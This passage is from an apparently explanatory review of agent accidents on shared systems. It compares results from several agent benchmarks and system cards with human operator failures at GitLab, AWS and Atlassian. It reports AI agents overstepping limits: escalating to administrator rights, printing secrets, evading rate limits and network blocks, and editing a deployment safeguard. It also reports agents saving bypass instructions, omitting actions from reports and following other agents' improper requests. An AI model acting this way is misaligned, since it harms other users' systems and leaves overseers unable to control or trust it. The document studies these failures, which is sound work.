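Another column in the published results, "under completion", doesn't match its definition, which is the share of runs in which the agent neither did the intended action nor overstepped. By that definition, every run is a safe success, an overstep or an under-completion, so the three shares should add up to 100%. For DeepSeek-v4 they add up to 121.4%, because the paper prints 38.3% for under-completion where the definition gives 16.9%. The other four rows have the same problem. The printed numbers would make sense if they covered every run in which the agent failed to do the intended action,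 including those in which it did something else, but Ji and colleagues do not say that they do.

The figures for questions, refusals and deferrals agree with the corrected totals. For Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, they add up to 51.5%, compared with 51.6% from the definition. DeepSeek-v4, however, has 11 percentage points left over, which may be runs that ended with an empty message. A language model classified the agents' final messages, and a person who rechecked 100 of them agreed in 85 cases. The person classified six of the 20 messages the model had labelled as refusals as questions instead, so agents probably refused even less often than the table shows.

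### What the fixed surroundings leave out

Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and none of the three tested models is its developer's latest. Newer models may ask at better moments, though the evidence so far is thin. *SWE-Journey* (2026) compares two newer models in one case, on one forum's code, in which an administrator who could not program wanted broken attachments repaired. Claude Opus 5 asked a clarifying question and kept the system's standard way of recording where files are. GPT-5.6 Sol started correctly, but vague follow-up messages led it to stray from the functions it was supposed to use.

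Accident rates in real work could be higher or lower than in this test. Ji and colleagues call their rates a "lower-bound stress test", but they also list differences that should make accidents rarer in real companies, which add human approval and have staff and records that can help to identify the right object. However, real systems also contain more objects that an agent could confuse, which would raise the rate.

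UnderSpecBench's largest gap is that it can't show what agents do when they can look up facts about dependents, because it never varies the agents' surroundings. A version for the preview route might put a list of the services behind each route in only half of the containers. If agents deleted `preview-b` equally often with and without the list, the list would have made no difference, and the command logs would show whether they had opened it.

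Wu and colleagues reversed the design, keeping the wording fixed and varying the workspace. In their main example, a user asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file called the Makefile determines what this command deletes. In one workspace the command removes only the build folder, and in the other it also removes the source code and the project's history.

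They built 102 dangerous tasks on this principle, each with a harmless twin that has the same request and the same command. Six existing systems for approving or undoing commands let between 35.3% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. The requests were already clear, so clearer wording could not have prevented the harm.

These tasks also vary how easily an agent could discover the danger. Some hide the harmful step in a script or Makefile that the agent can read before running, while others put it in a compiled program, where reading the file reveals very little. All of them damage files in the user's own project, so they don't test whether an agent would find out that another team depends on something before removing it.

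## Other tests of agents in realistic environments

An agent in UnderSpecBench had to work out what the user meant, but nothing in its container stopped it from doing the job. In ordinary work, files go missing and servers refuse requests, and the agent has to decide what it will do to finish. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test that decision and how agents behave when they run for a long time or work alongside a user who is still editing.

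### When something ordinary breaks

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents small tasks and introduced errors. In one task, the user asks for a two-sentence summary of a file that does not exist. In others, a script needs a program that is missing, the agent does not have permission to read a file, a web page returns "not found", or a server enforces a rate limit (a cap on requests that stops one client from crowding out the rest). The team also ran the same tasks without errors for comparison. Nobody attacked the agents or planted misleading text.

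The paper defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error. A language model searched the logs for 13 kinds of behaviour and rated the severity of each. In a sample, human experts agreed with the model on the kind of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and on its severity in 89.2%. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The model found only one such behaviour in 406 successful runs without an error. The errors therefore account for nearly all of the unsafe behaviour.

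The experiment covered eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four harnesses, plus a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 had the most runs, and the table shows its medium- and high-severity counts for the four kinds of behaviour that matter most on shared systems.

| Error | Runs | Sought or used administrator rights | Changed access permissions | Evaded a remote limit or block | Read files outside the task |
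|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File missing | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Script's dependency missing | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No permission to read file | 72 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| File needs administrator rights | 72 | 44 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| Web page not found | 480 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| Web page incomplete | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate limit | 72 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 |

When the error was a refusal, agents often tried to get past it. The refusal was in their context, so they had been told about the barrier. But error messages seldom explain why a barrier is there, and an agent may treat the refusal as another fault to fix.

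Some of these labels are debatable. In the tasks with protected files, the user had asked for the protected file, and the agent's account could use `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights, without a password. Jha and colleagues rate reading the file this way as high severity, though many people would want an agent to do so on their own laptop. It is riskier on a shared server, where a file's permissions may be the only sign that a colleague wanted to keep others out.

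After a permission error, one agent searched the machine, opened the log of past `sudo` commands and discovered that it had administrator rights too. It then printed every setting and secret in its environment, including the researchers' OpenAI key, and took the requested value from that output without opening the file.

The 64.9% figure is not an accident rate. By the paper's run counts, about 43% of the runs used the missing web page, and a different mix of errors would have given a different total. The 13 kinds also include advising a user to loosen a permission and preparing an email to a stranger, which the agents could only pretend to send. The containers held no colleagues' work, so the test could not record damage to it.

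The same model responded very differently to the same error depending on the harness. When GPT-5 lacked permission to read a file, it sought or used administrator rights 14 times in 18 runs in Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, but only once in 18 runs in Claw Code, an open-source programming harness. A company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another may therefore learn little about the risk.

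Agents also did not mention 41% of their successful medium- and high-severity actions in the final message to the user. On a shared server, a user who was not told about such an action would have no reason to warn anyone.

In the pilot, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, and half of the runs used a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a stated goal. Medium- or high-severity behaviour appeared in 53 of the 80 runs. There were 52 such behaviours in the runs that used this mode and 39 in the rest, which supports OpenAI's suspicion that persistence contributes to overreach.

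In one persistent run, the agent was searching for a dataset that had never existed. It traced a download failure to a network block, recorded this in the project's memory and stopped. When the harness prompted it to continue, it found a way around the block and saved instructions for doing so to the same memory, where later agents would read them. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

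Newer models respond better to refusals of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after an agent has hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In a related test, a second model had blocked the agent's action and told it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Sol's rate was probably lower in this test partly because of the explicit instruction, though the tasks also differ.

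However, prompts alone may not be enough. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studied blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or reliable. It tested nine leading models of the time on 90 tasks in realistic computer environments and found high rates throughout. Adding context to the prompt or asking the agent to reflect helped only a little. Smaller models looked safer, but only because they were less capable of carrying out the tasks. Similarly, Jha and colleagues found that five of their 13 behaviours became more common with each more capable OpenAI model, although they had too few runs per model to be confident.

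Some agents in the study also acted in ways that did not follow from their reasoning. Such an agent may have the relevant fact, and even write it down, without using it. All nine models date from October 2025 or earlier, so the study's rates are weak evidence about Astra or Opus 4.8.

### Agents left running

Most of these runs end within minutes or hours. For *Agents of Chaos*, researchers kept six agents running in a live laboratory in February 2026. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

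In one case, a dispute over confidentiality led to a request that an agent remove sensitive information from email. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its email client without properly checking whether the information was gone. This cut off a service its owner relied on, but disabling a client doesn't delete messages from the mail provider's server, so the information may still have been there. The agent could have checked the mailbox or told the owner that it couldn't delete the message.

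In other cases, agents used computing resources without limit. These cases included loops and a denial of service, where a system becomes too overloaded to work. Each agent had a separate machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, so an agent like this would mostly have exhausted its own disk and processor. On a shared cluster, the same loop would have slowed everyone's jobs.

The study had no control group or fixed set of tasks, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. However, twenty people improvising may find problems that nobody would have thought to include in a benchmark. The study also documents some attempts that the agents resisted. The results cannot show whether Kimi K2.5 is more dangerous than Claude Opus 4.6, because the two models ran on separate chat servers and had different conversations.

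Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the researchers installed a new version of the agent software partway through the study. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work on their own. The study is therefore a better guide to agents under pressure from people than to agents working unattended.

OpenAI has since run more controlled tests of long-running agents for dots, a product it launched in September 2026. Dots work continuously and use GPT-6 Astra. One test changed the agent's permissions or the scope of its task partway through. The agents handled 45 of 49 cases correctly, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. The four cases they handled incorrectly involved some ambiguity about what was still allowed.

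In another test, an agent did a series of tasks in one workspace. What the agent was allowed to do often changed from one task to the next, and when the user didn't say so, the agent had to infer the change from business records and earlier decisions. Moderate violations, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI observed no severe violations.

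A longer series gives an agent more chances to overstep. If each task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would by itself raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The rest of the increase may be chance, or the agents may have had more trouble keeping track of permissions as tasks accumulated. Most of the facts the agents needed were in the records, so this is one of the few tests in which failure to look something up is a likely cause of overstepping.

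### Preserving a user's changes

Developers also test directly for accidental destruction. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent works on a programming task in a workspace that contains changes it did not make. The testers place these changes where the agent is likely to overwrite them and score it on how well it preserves them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder version, in which an agent works for a long time and then has to undo its own changes while keeping simulated edits by a user. The user does not say which edits to protect, so the agent has to work out which changes are its own from the state of the files and its record of what it did. In the table, 1.00 is a perfect score.

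| Model | Avoided destruction | Undid its changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on avoiding destruction but 0.08 on preserving the user's work in a long session. Someone who saw only the first score would have thought the model could safely clean up after itself. GPT-5.5 did far better at preserving work, with a score of 0.57, because OpenAI had trained its agents for this situation, but it still lost a lot of work. In real use, the difficulty depends on whether the agent can still tell its own changes from the user's after hours of work, perhaps with the early conversation replaced by a summary.

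GPT-5.6 did not improve further on the overwrite test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of testing, and that the smaller models Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. The comparison may not be quite fair, because OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them.

An agent can protect a user's changes by doing very little, so OpenAI also measures how often the agent both completes the task correctly and leaves the changes alone. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 0.44 on this measure. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol preserved the changes but got the task wrong in 39% of runs. An operator who looks only at avoidance might choose a model that preserves changes mainly because it fails at its tasks.

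### Better scores and continuing accidents

According to the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.5 had the best scores so far for protecting a user's work. But when OpenAI had the model continue real internal programming sessions, it acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. Nearly all the misbehaviour in that comparison was of low severity. Both results can be correct, because the scored tests contain planted conflicts that resemble situations OpenAI trained for, while the real sessions contain whatever work employees were doing. A model can also treat someone else's code as its own without destroying it.

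The results in the GPT-5.6 card are more consistent, since the slightly lower overwrite score fits with the rise in serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's simulation. But the overwrite test probably would not have predicted that the agent would delete the three substituted virtual machines, because the test covers edits inside one workspace and the agent's mistake was in choosing which machines to delete.

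A model could score perfectly on preserving other people's edits and still delete files by accident. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the home-directory deletions happened when the model tried to redirect `$HOME`, the setting programs use to find a user's files, to a temporary folder and wiped the real home directory. OpenAI counted "a handful" of cases, all with safeguards switched off.

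OpenAI built tests for GPT-6 Astra that use email, messaging, project management and sales software. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but all of them could be completed safely. The table shows how often the agents caused unintended outcomes, with and without instructions on when to ask the user for approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no instructions | Astra, no instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions | Astra, with instructions |
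|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The instructions alone eliminated GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive actions, so much of the problem was that the model didn't know when to ask for approval, or didn't see that the situation called for it. Service disruptions did not fall. This could be because an agent that doesn't realise an action will interrupt a service has no reason to ask, but with rates this low it could also be chance.

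OpenAI does not give the number of runs beside these figures, so it is unclear how close to zero the true rate is when the measured rate is zero. For example, zero destructive actions in 1,000 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

OpenAI also repeated its simulation of internal programming work with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor raised serious flags (level 3) for 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's rate of 0.063% is a large improvement, but it would still produce about 630 serious flags in a million similar tasks.

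Several of the flagged cases involved shared systems. In one, the user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception and tried again. In another, the user wanted fake accounts in a staging workspace. When the application blocked this, Astra wrote the accounts directly into the underlying database. Astra had already encountered the restriction in both cases, so it needed permission from whoever maintained the safeguard rather than a better description of the system.

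In 9.6% of these tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. But Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned this possibility, so suspicion that appears in the written reasoning does not explain the improvement.

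*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts on everyday tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The objection is sound against the claim that Astra is "better aligned" in general, but weaker against the narrower finding that Astra did less damage than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, which is what someone choosing a model for routine operations needs to know.

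### Other people and other agents in the test

None of the overwrite scores covers a colleague's computing job or another team's database. In the experiments by Kanchi and by Anthropic, agents cancelled each other's jobs or disabled each other's accounts. Those experiments come closer to these cases because the other agents had their own work to lose.

OpenAI has tested how agents respond to messages from other agents. It gave a browsing task to an agent that had no internet access but could reach a simulated message board filled with requests to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol participated on the board in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52%. Astra participated in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. The test measures whether other agents can persuade an agent to misbehave, but not whether it would interfere with their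 running jobs, because the simulated agents have none.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, included in OpenAI's Astra card, did involve other people's property, though all of it was simulated. Astra faced difficult security exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, for example by contributing malicious code. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A written boundary had a similarly large effect on Claude Code in the experiment by Qu and colleagues.

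Astra often reasoned about what was in scope before going beyond it, so the missing sentence does not fully explain its behaviour. It also often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it recognised in its reasoning that they were automated. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacked only projects it correctly believed were fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

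## Human operators compared with agents

None of these experiments included people doing the same job, so accidents that seem typical of agents may be typical of anyone running powerful commands on a system they only partly understand. Engineers damaged shared systems for decades before agents could, and several companies have published long reviews of how it happened.

### Operators as a cause of failure

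*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examines failure records from three large, unnamed internet services: a portal with email and newsgroups, a service that hosted content for customers, and a service whose users mostly read. The portal recorded 296 component failures in seven months, 40 of which led to service failures. The hosting service recorded 205 component failures in three months, which led to 56 service failures. The third company supplied records only of its service failures, of which there were 21 in six months. The paper counts operators as a component that can fail, and attributes each service failure to the first component that failed in the chain.

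*Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2004) reports that operator error caused 19% to 36% of service failures at three companies. It was the largest single cause at two of them. At the third, network problems caused 76% of failures.

Hardware and software faults outnumbered operator errors in the records, but spare components hid most of them from users, so the shares above do not mean that people fail more often than machines. Spare components help little with an operator's mistake, because operators tend to change files that affect the whole service or a large part of it. An agent with an operator's permissions changes the same files, so redundancy meant for broken hardware will probably do little to contain the agent's mistakes.

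Most of the operator errors happened during ordinary maintenance, and more than half of those that caused service failures were wrong settings. At the portal, an operator set up a mail server without a small program that looks up usernames, not realising that the server depended on it to check who had sent each newsgroup posting. When the check failed, the server discarded the posting without an error message. Users discovered the problem when some of their postings never appeared.

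Another accident destroyed one company's failure records while Oppenheimer and colleagues were studying them. The records were in a database with two backups, a tape and a nightly copy on a second machine. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half. Staff knew this but gave fixing it low priority because they had the nightly copy. Then the disk with the main database failed. Later that evening, before anyone noticed the failure, an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine.

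The operator needed to know that the main copy was gone and that this machine held the other one. Both facts were probably available to anyone who looked, but the operator had no particular reason to look that evening. By contrast, staff knew the tape was broken and accepted the risk of leaving it that way. Oppenheimer and colleagues count both the operator's action and the failure to fix the tape as operator errors, though "arguably understandable ones". They add that systems built to hide failures can also hide from operators how little protection is left.

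### Volunteers on a test service

Failure records leave out the mistakes that operators catch in time, so Nagaraja and colleagues watched people work. They built a small auction website with two web servers, five application servers, one database and simulated customers. They asked 21 volunteers to maintain it or to find and repair a fault. Fourteen were graduate students, five were professional programmers and two ran computer systems for the university department. Each volunteer had a diagram of the system, written instructions and a live chart of how many requests the system was handling. A program recorded every command and its result.

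The volunteers made 42 mistakes in 43 runs. Twenty-four were wrong settings and 14 were faulty restarts. Nineteen of the 42 mistakes reduced the number of requests the site could handle. One task, adding an application server, took about an hour. Only two of the 14 volunteers who tried it made no configuration mistakes and disrupted the service no more than necessary.

Several of the mistakes closely resemble those of agents. The web server machines had two copies of the web server program installed, and in at least four runs the volunteer started the wrong one, a wrong-target error that sometimes took the whole site down. Five of the 14 people adding an application server made an overscope error. They shut down both web servers at once, although the diagram in front of them showed both and they could have kept the site running by changing one at a time.

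Volunteers also took error messages too literally. Some read a suggestion in a log to raise the limit on the number of clients and did so without asking what the real problem was, much as an agent might take one of Prisma's error messages for an instruction. In the hardest task, the database's disk was failing intermittently. Three of the four experts who tried it had not found the cause after an average of two hours. Two of them had opened the right log and seen several messages about the disk but ignored them, so more information would not have helped them.

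Inspecting a system carefully can damage it too. One volunteer accidentally made the database's whole directory read-only while trying to inspect its files thoroughly. Nothing happened at first, because the database already had the files open. After its next restart, it would have failed to write to them, and somebody else might have been on duty by then.

Experts made mistakes in a large fraction of their runs, partly because they did most of the hardest tasks, so the results don't establish how much experience helps. Nagaraja and colleagues also did not set out to measure how often operators err in general. But their volunteers were in roughly the position of an agent at the start of a session, since they had good documents but had not worked with the system before, and they made about one mistake per run.

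### GitLab and the wrong database server

Experienced staff can misjudge a system they work on every day. In January 2017 GitLab.com, a website where programmers keep code, ran its live database on a server called db1 and kept a standby copy on db2. On the evening of the 31st, heavy load left db2 too far behind to catch up. To repair it, someone had to empty db2's data directory and copy everything from db1 again.

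According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer emptied the directory on db2, the standby database, and started the copying program, which hung without useful output. The team changed settings on the live database, db1, restarted it and tried again, with the same result. At about 23:30 an engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files on the standby and tried to empty its directory again, but ran the command on db1 by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped the command a second or two later. In an earlier account, GitLab (2017) reported that about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained.

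Researchers who study operators would call this a failure of situation awareness. The GitLab engineers had trouble with all three parts of Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises as perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will probably happen to them next.

The famous failure is the one of perception. The engineer didn't check the server's name, although one short command would have confirmed it. GitLab later set out to change the command prompt so that engineers could more easily tell which server they were on.

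An earlier misunderstanding explains why anyone was deleting files. The copying program had not broken down but was waiting silently for the live database to start sending data. The people working that evening had almost no way to know that this was normal, because another GitLab engineer who knew it was not around, and neither GitLab's procedures nor the program's official documentation explained it clearly.

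The third failure was GitLab's mistaken belief that it had working backups. The daily backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them. GitLab had never switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed that the other backups were enough. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups. The company recovered from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take six hours earlier for a trial in staging. It still lost database changes from those six hours, including about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

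*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on how well operators take in their surroundings. GitLab's engineers had been dealing with heavy load for hours by the time of the deletion, and InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists fatigue among the causes. An agent doesn't tire, but the start of a long session can drop out of its context window. The result is roughly similar to fatigue, though the cause is different and rest would not help.

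### One wrong input at Amazon

Four weeks after the GitLab accident, a similar mistake at Amazon disrupted S3, AWS's storage service, and affected far more people. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), staff were investigating a slow billing system on 28 February when an authorised employee followed an established written procedure to remove a few servers. One of the command's inputs was wrong, so it removed more servers than intended.

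Two other parts of S3 relied on the extra servers. One tracks where every stored object is, and the other assigns space to new objects. Both needed a full restart, during which S3 in that region could not serve requests. The service took more than four hours to return to normal. Nobody had fully restarted either part in Amazon's larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown so much since then that the restart took longer than expected. The staff's knowledge of how to undo the damage had gone out of date without anyone making a mistake.

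The S3 outage also prevented customers from starting new virtual machines in the region. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) lists Slack and Trello, two popular workplace tools, among the outside services that had problems. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public status page because the software for editing that page depended on S3.

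King calls the cause a typo. If so, the employee knew which servers to remove but entered a wrong value, which makes this a slip and not a context failure. AWS does not say how the wrong value got there, but the tool accepted it either way. AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum capacity. That limit does not depend on what the operator believes, so it should stop an agent as well as it stops a person.

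### The wrong kind of identifier at Atlassian

In April 2022 Atlassian, which sells software that companies use to plan and document their work, wanted to delete an outdated app from its customers' sites. Atlassian (2022) explains that one team asked for the deletion and another ran it. The first team supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app on each site. The API accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without warning whether it was an app or a site. Within 23 minutes a script had deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

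Atlassian had taken precautions that many companies would consider thorough, and each missed the mistake for its own reason.

| Precaution | Why it missed the mistake |
|---|---|
| Peer review of the script | Reviewers looked at which part of the API the script called and how, and did not check what the identifiers referred to. |
| A trial in staging | The identifiers did not exist in staging, so the trial could not reveal that they were wrong. |
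| A first run on 30 live sites | The team had collected those 30 identifiers before the misunderstanding, and they were correct. |
| Internal monitoring | The script deleted the sites through a standard process, so nothing looked abnormal. |

The first customer complaint arrived eight minutes after the script started. If the script worked at a steady pace, about two-thirds of the sites still existed at that point. Staff didn't connect the complaint to the script until more than an hour later, long after the script had finished. The deletion had also removed customers' contact details and the web addresses they needed to request support, so many of them could not report the problem in the usual way.

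Atlassian had backups and could restore a single site, but it had never prepared to restore hundreds at once into a system that other customers were using. The first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. A second method, which reused the old identifiers, cut this to about 12 hours per site. The last customers got their sites back after 14 days. Before the incident, Atlassian could have truthfully said that it could undo the deletion of a site, but that answer would have been badly misleading about restoring 883 of them.

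This accident is close to what researchers call a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in *Behind Human Error*, a book on accidents in complex systems, defines this as doing something that would be right if the device were in one configuration while it is in another. A mode error therefore requires both a person who has lost track of the configuration and a device that responds to the same input differently depending on it. The two database servers at GitLab fit the definition well, since the same command was correct on one and disastrous on the other. At Atlassian, the meaning of the command changed with the type of identifier, which is not quite a mode but misleads people in the same way.

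Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, studied pilots of highly automated airliners. They argue that the more ways a machine has of doing a task, the more its supervisor has to know, and the harder it is to track what the machine is doing. They also found that more autonomous systems seem to create new types of mode problem. The DataTalks.Club accident suggests how this could apply to agents. Grigorev, like a pilot using an autopilot, had to keep track of a configuration (the state file) that something else was changing.

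### An outdated plan at AWS

Ordinary automation, with neither a person nor a language model in the loop, can make the same sort of mistake. In October 2025 it took down DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in one of Amazon's main regions. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that assigns addresses to DynamoDB's names, and three independent copies of a program called the Enactor put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what went wrong:

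1. One Enactor took a plan, confirmed that it was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it to one name after another. Unusual delays forced it to retry several times.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
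4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran and was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one, and DynamoDB's main name was left with no addresses at all.

This is a large-scale example of the gap between checking and acting. The clean-up also used age as a shortcut for deciding that a plan was no longer needed. Three agents took the same shortcut when they deleted a file named `.env.old`.

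The automation could not repair the damage because the Enactors could not apply further updates without an active plan. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure. Other services, including the load balancers, took until the afternoon to recover. The load balancers automatically remove any machine that fails a health check. New machines were going into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some failed the check even though they were healthy. The system kept removing working machines and putting them back until engineers switched off part of the automatic response.

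Engineers did well at noticing that the automation had misjudged the situation and overriding it. They also had to restore the system that manages Amazon's physical servers, with no existing recovery procedure to follow. They tried several measures, taking care not to make things worse, before slowing the incoming work and restarting selected machines. No agent was involved, so the published account can't show whether one would have managed this.

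### People and agents on the six questions

In the table, "evidence" means that accidents or experiments support the statements about both people and agents. "Argument" means that the contrast is plausible but nobody has measured it in the work described so far.

| Question | People | Agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is this? | Confuse similar servers and programs, as at GitLab and in the volunteer study. | Guess at a nearby object when a request is vague. | Evidence that both do it, none on who does it more. |
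| Is it live or a trial copy? | Regular staff usually know from daily use. | Depend on labels, instructions and command output. | Argument. |
| Who owns it? | Often know, or know whom to ask. | Depend on records or on asking the user. | Argument. Atlassian's case shows that a request between colleagues can pass on an error. |
| What depends on it? | May know of users that no document lists, but miss others, as at the portal. | Can search many sources quickly, but often act without looking. | Evidence for the failures, argument for the advantages. |
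| Is the information current? | Rely on old knowledge, as with the restart of S3. | Rely on early readings and old notes. | Evidence for both, and for ordinary automation. |
| Can anyone undo it? | GitLab and Atlassian overestimated what they could restore. | At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, neither the agent nor its user foresaw the loss of the backups. | Evidence that both misjudge it. |

Human operators usually know things nobody has written down. In the GitLab accident, one engineer knew why the copying program was silent, but this knowledge didn't help because that engineer was not there. An agent might have done better, since the program is part of PostgreSQL and an agent could have searched the public source code for the reason in a few minutes. But the tests by Ji and colleagues and the bug reports collected by Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that agents often don't use this ability.

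People are also thought to hesitate when something looks odd, and the cases partly support this. Grigorev cancelled Terraform's first run because the list of new resources was too long, and the engineer at GitLab stopped the deletion within seconds. But two experts in the volunteer study read the disk errors and ignored them, and at Atlassian nothing looked odd to the people running the script. When GPT-5.6 Sol could not find the three machines it was supposed to delete, it deleted three others. Most engineers would probably have gone back to the user at that point, but this comparison involves guessing about both people and agents.

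Agents and people differ less in speed than news stories suggest. A destructive command runs equally fast whoever issues it. An agent erased PocketOS's volume in nine seconds, and the engineer at GitLab removed nearly 300 gigabytes in about two seconds. People do take longer between commands. The volunteers took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks, which left time for them to reconsider or for a colleague to step in, while an agent can go through the same number of steps in minutes. It is unknown whether those pauses prevent many accidents.

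The number of agents may matter more. A company has a limited number of engineers with access to its production systems, and their habits differ, but it can start hundreds of copies of one agent, all with the same habits. This concern still rests mainly on reasoning, though the AWS outage is some evidence of a related danger. The three Enactors were copies of one program and each followed its rules, but two of them caused the damage by working at the same time. The Mythos 5 agents that shared a directory also caused damage this way.

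Some remedies that help people don't help agents. A clearer server name before every command helps an engineer who is looking at the screen, but a harness that returns only the command's output never shows that name to the model. Limits inside the system work better for agents. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that can delete anything and was preparing a delay before whole sites are deleted. Both measures apply to any caller, whether a person or an agent.

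Investigators may find it easier to learn from an agent's accident than from a person's, at least when they have the log and can check whether the server's name was in the agent's context. Anthropic could also rerun its agents' sessions from just before the damage. GitLab's review cannot establish what the engineer saw or was thinking at 23:30, and nobody can repeat the incident with the server's name in larger letters to see whether the engineer would still make the mistake.

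These two studies don't show whether people or agents have accidents more often, because neither study tested both. In the study by Nagaraja and colleagues, volunteers made 42 mistakes in 43 runs, while the agents tested by Ji and colleagues overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the volunteers' tasks took an hour or more and their count includes small errors that harmed nothing at the time, while the agents received short requests that were often deliberately vague.

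A fair experiment would give human operators and agents the same tasks, documents and permissions on the same system. The auction site would be a good start, since Nagaraja and colleagues published their instructions and the recorded commands. But volunteers who had never seen the site would lack experience with it, which is supposed to be people's main advantage. The experiment would therefore also need staff who had run the site for several months, and a second group of agents with a written version of what those staff knew. If the second group made far fewer mistakes than the first, missing knowledge would explain much of the problem, and companies could reduce the mistakes by writing that knowledge down.

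## Giving an agent knowledge of its surroundings

An agent can use what experienced staff know about a system only if someone records it where the agent can find it. Companies already keep some of these records for their engineers and ordinary automation. Each kind of record covers only some of the six questions, and the agent or its harness must fetch a record before the agent can use it.

### Labels, catalogues, maps and state files

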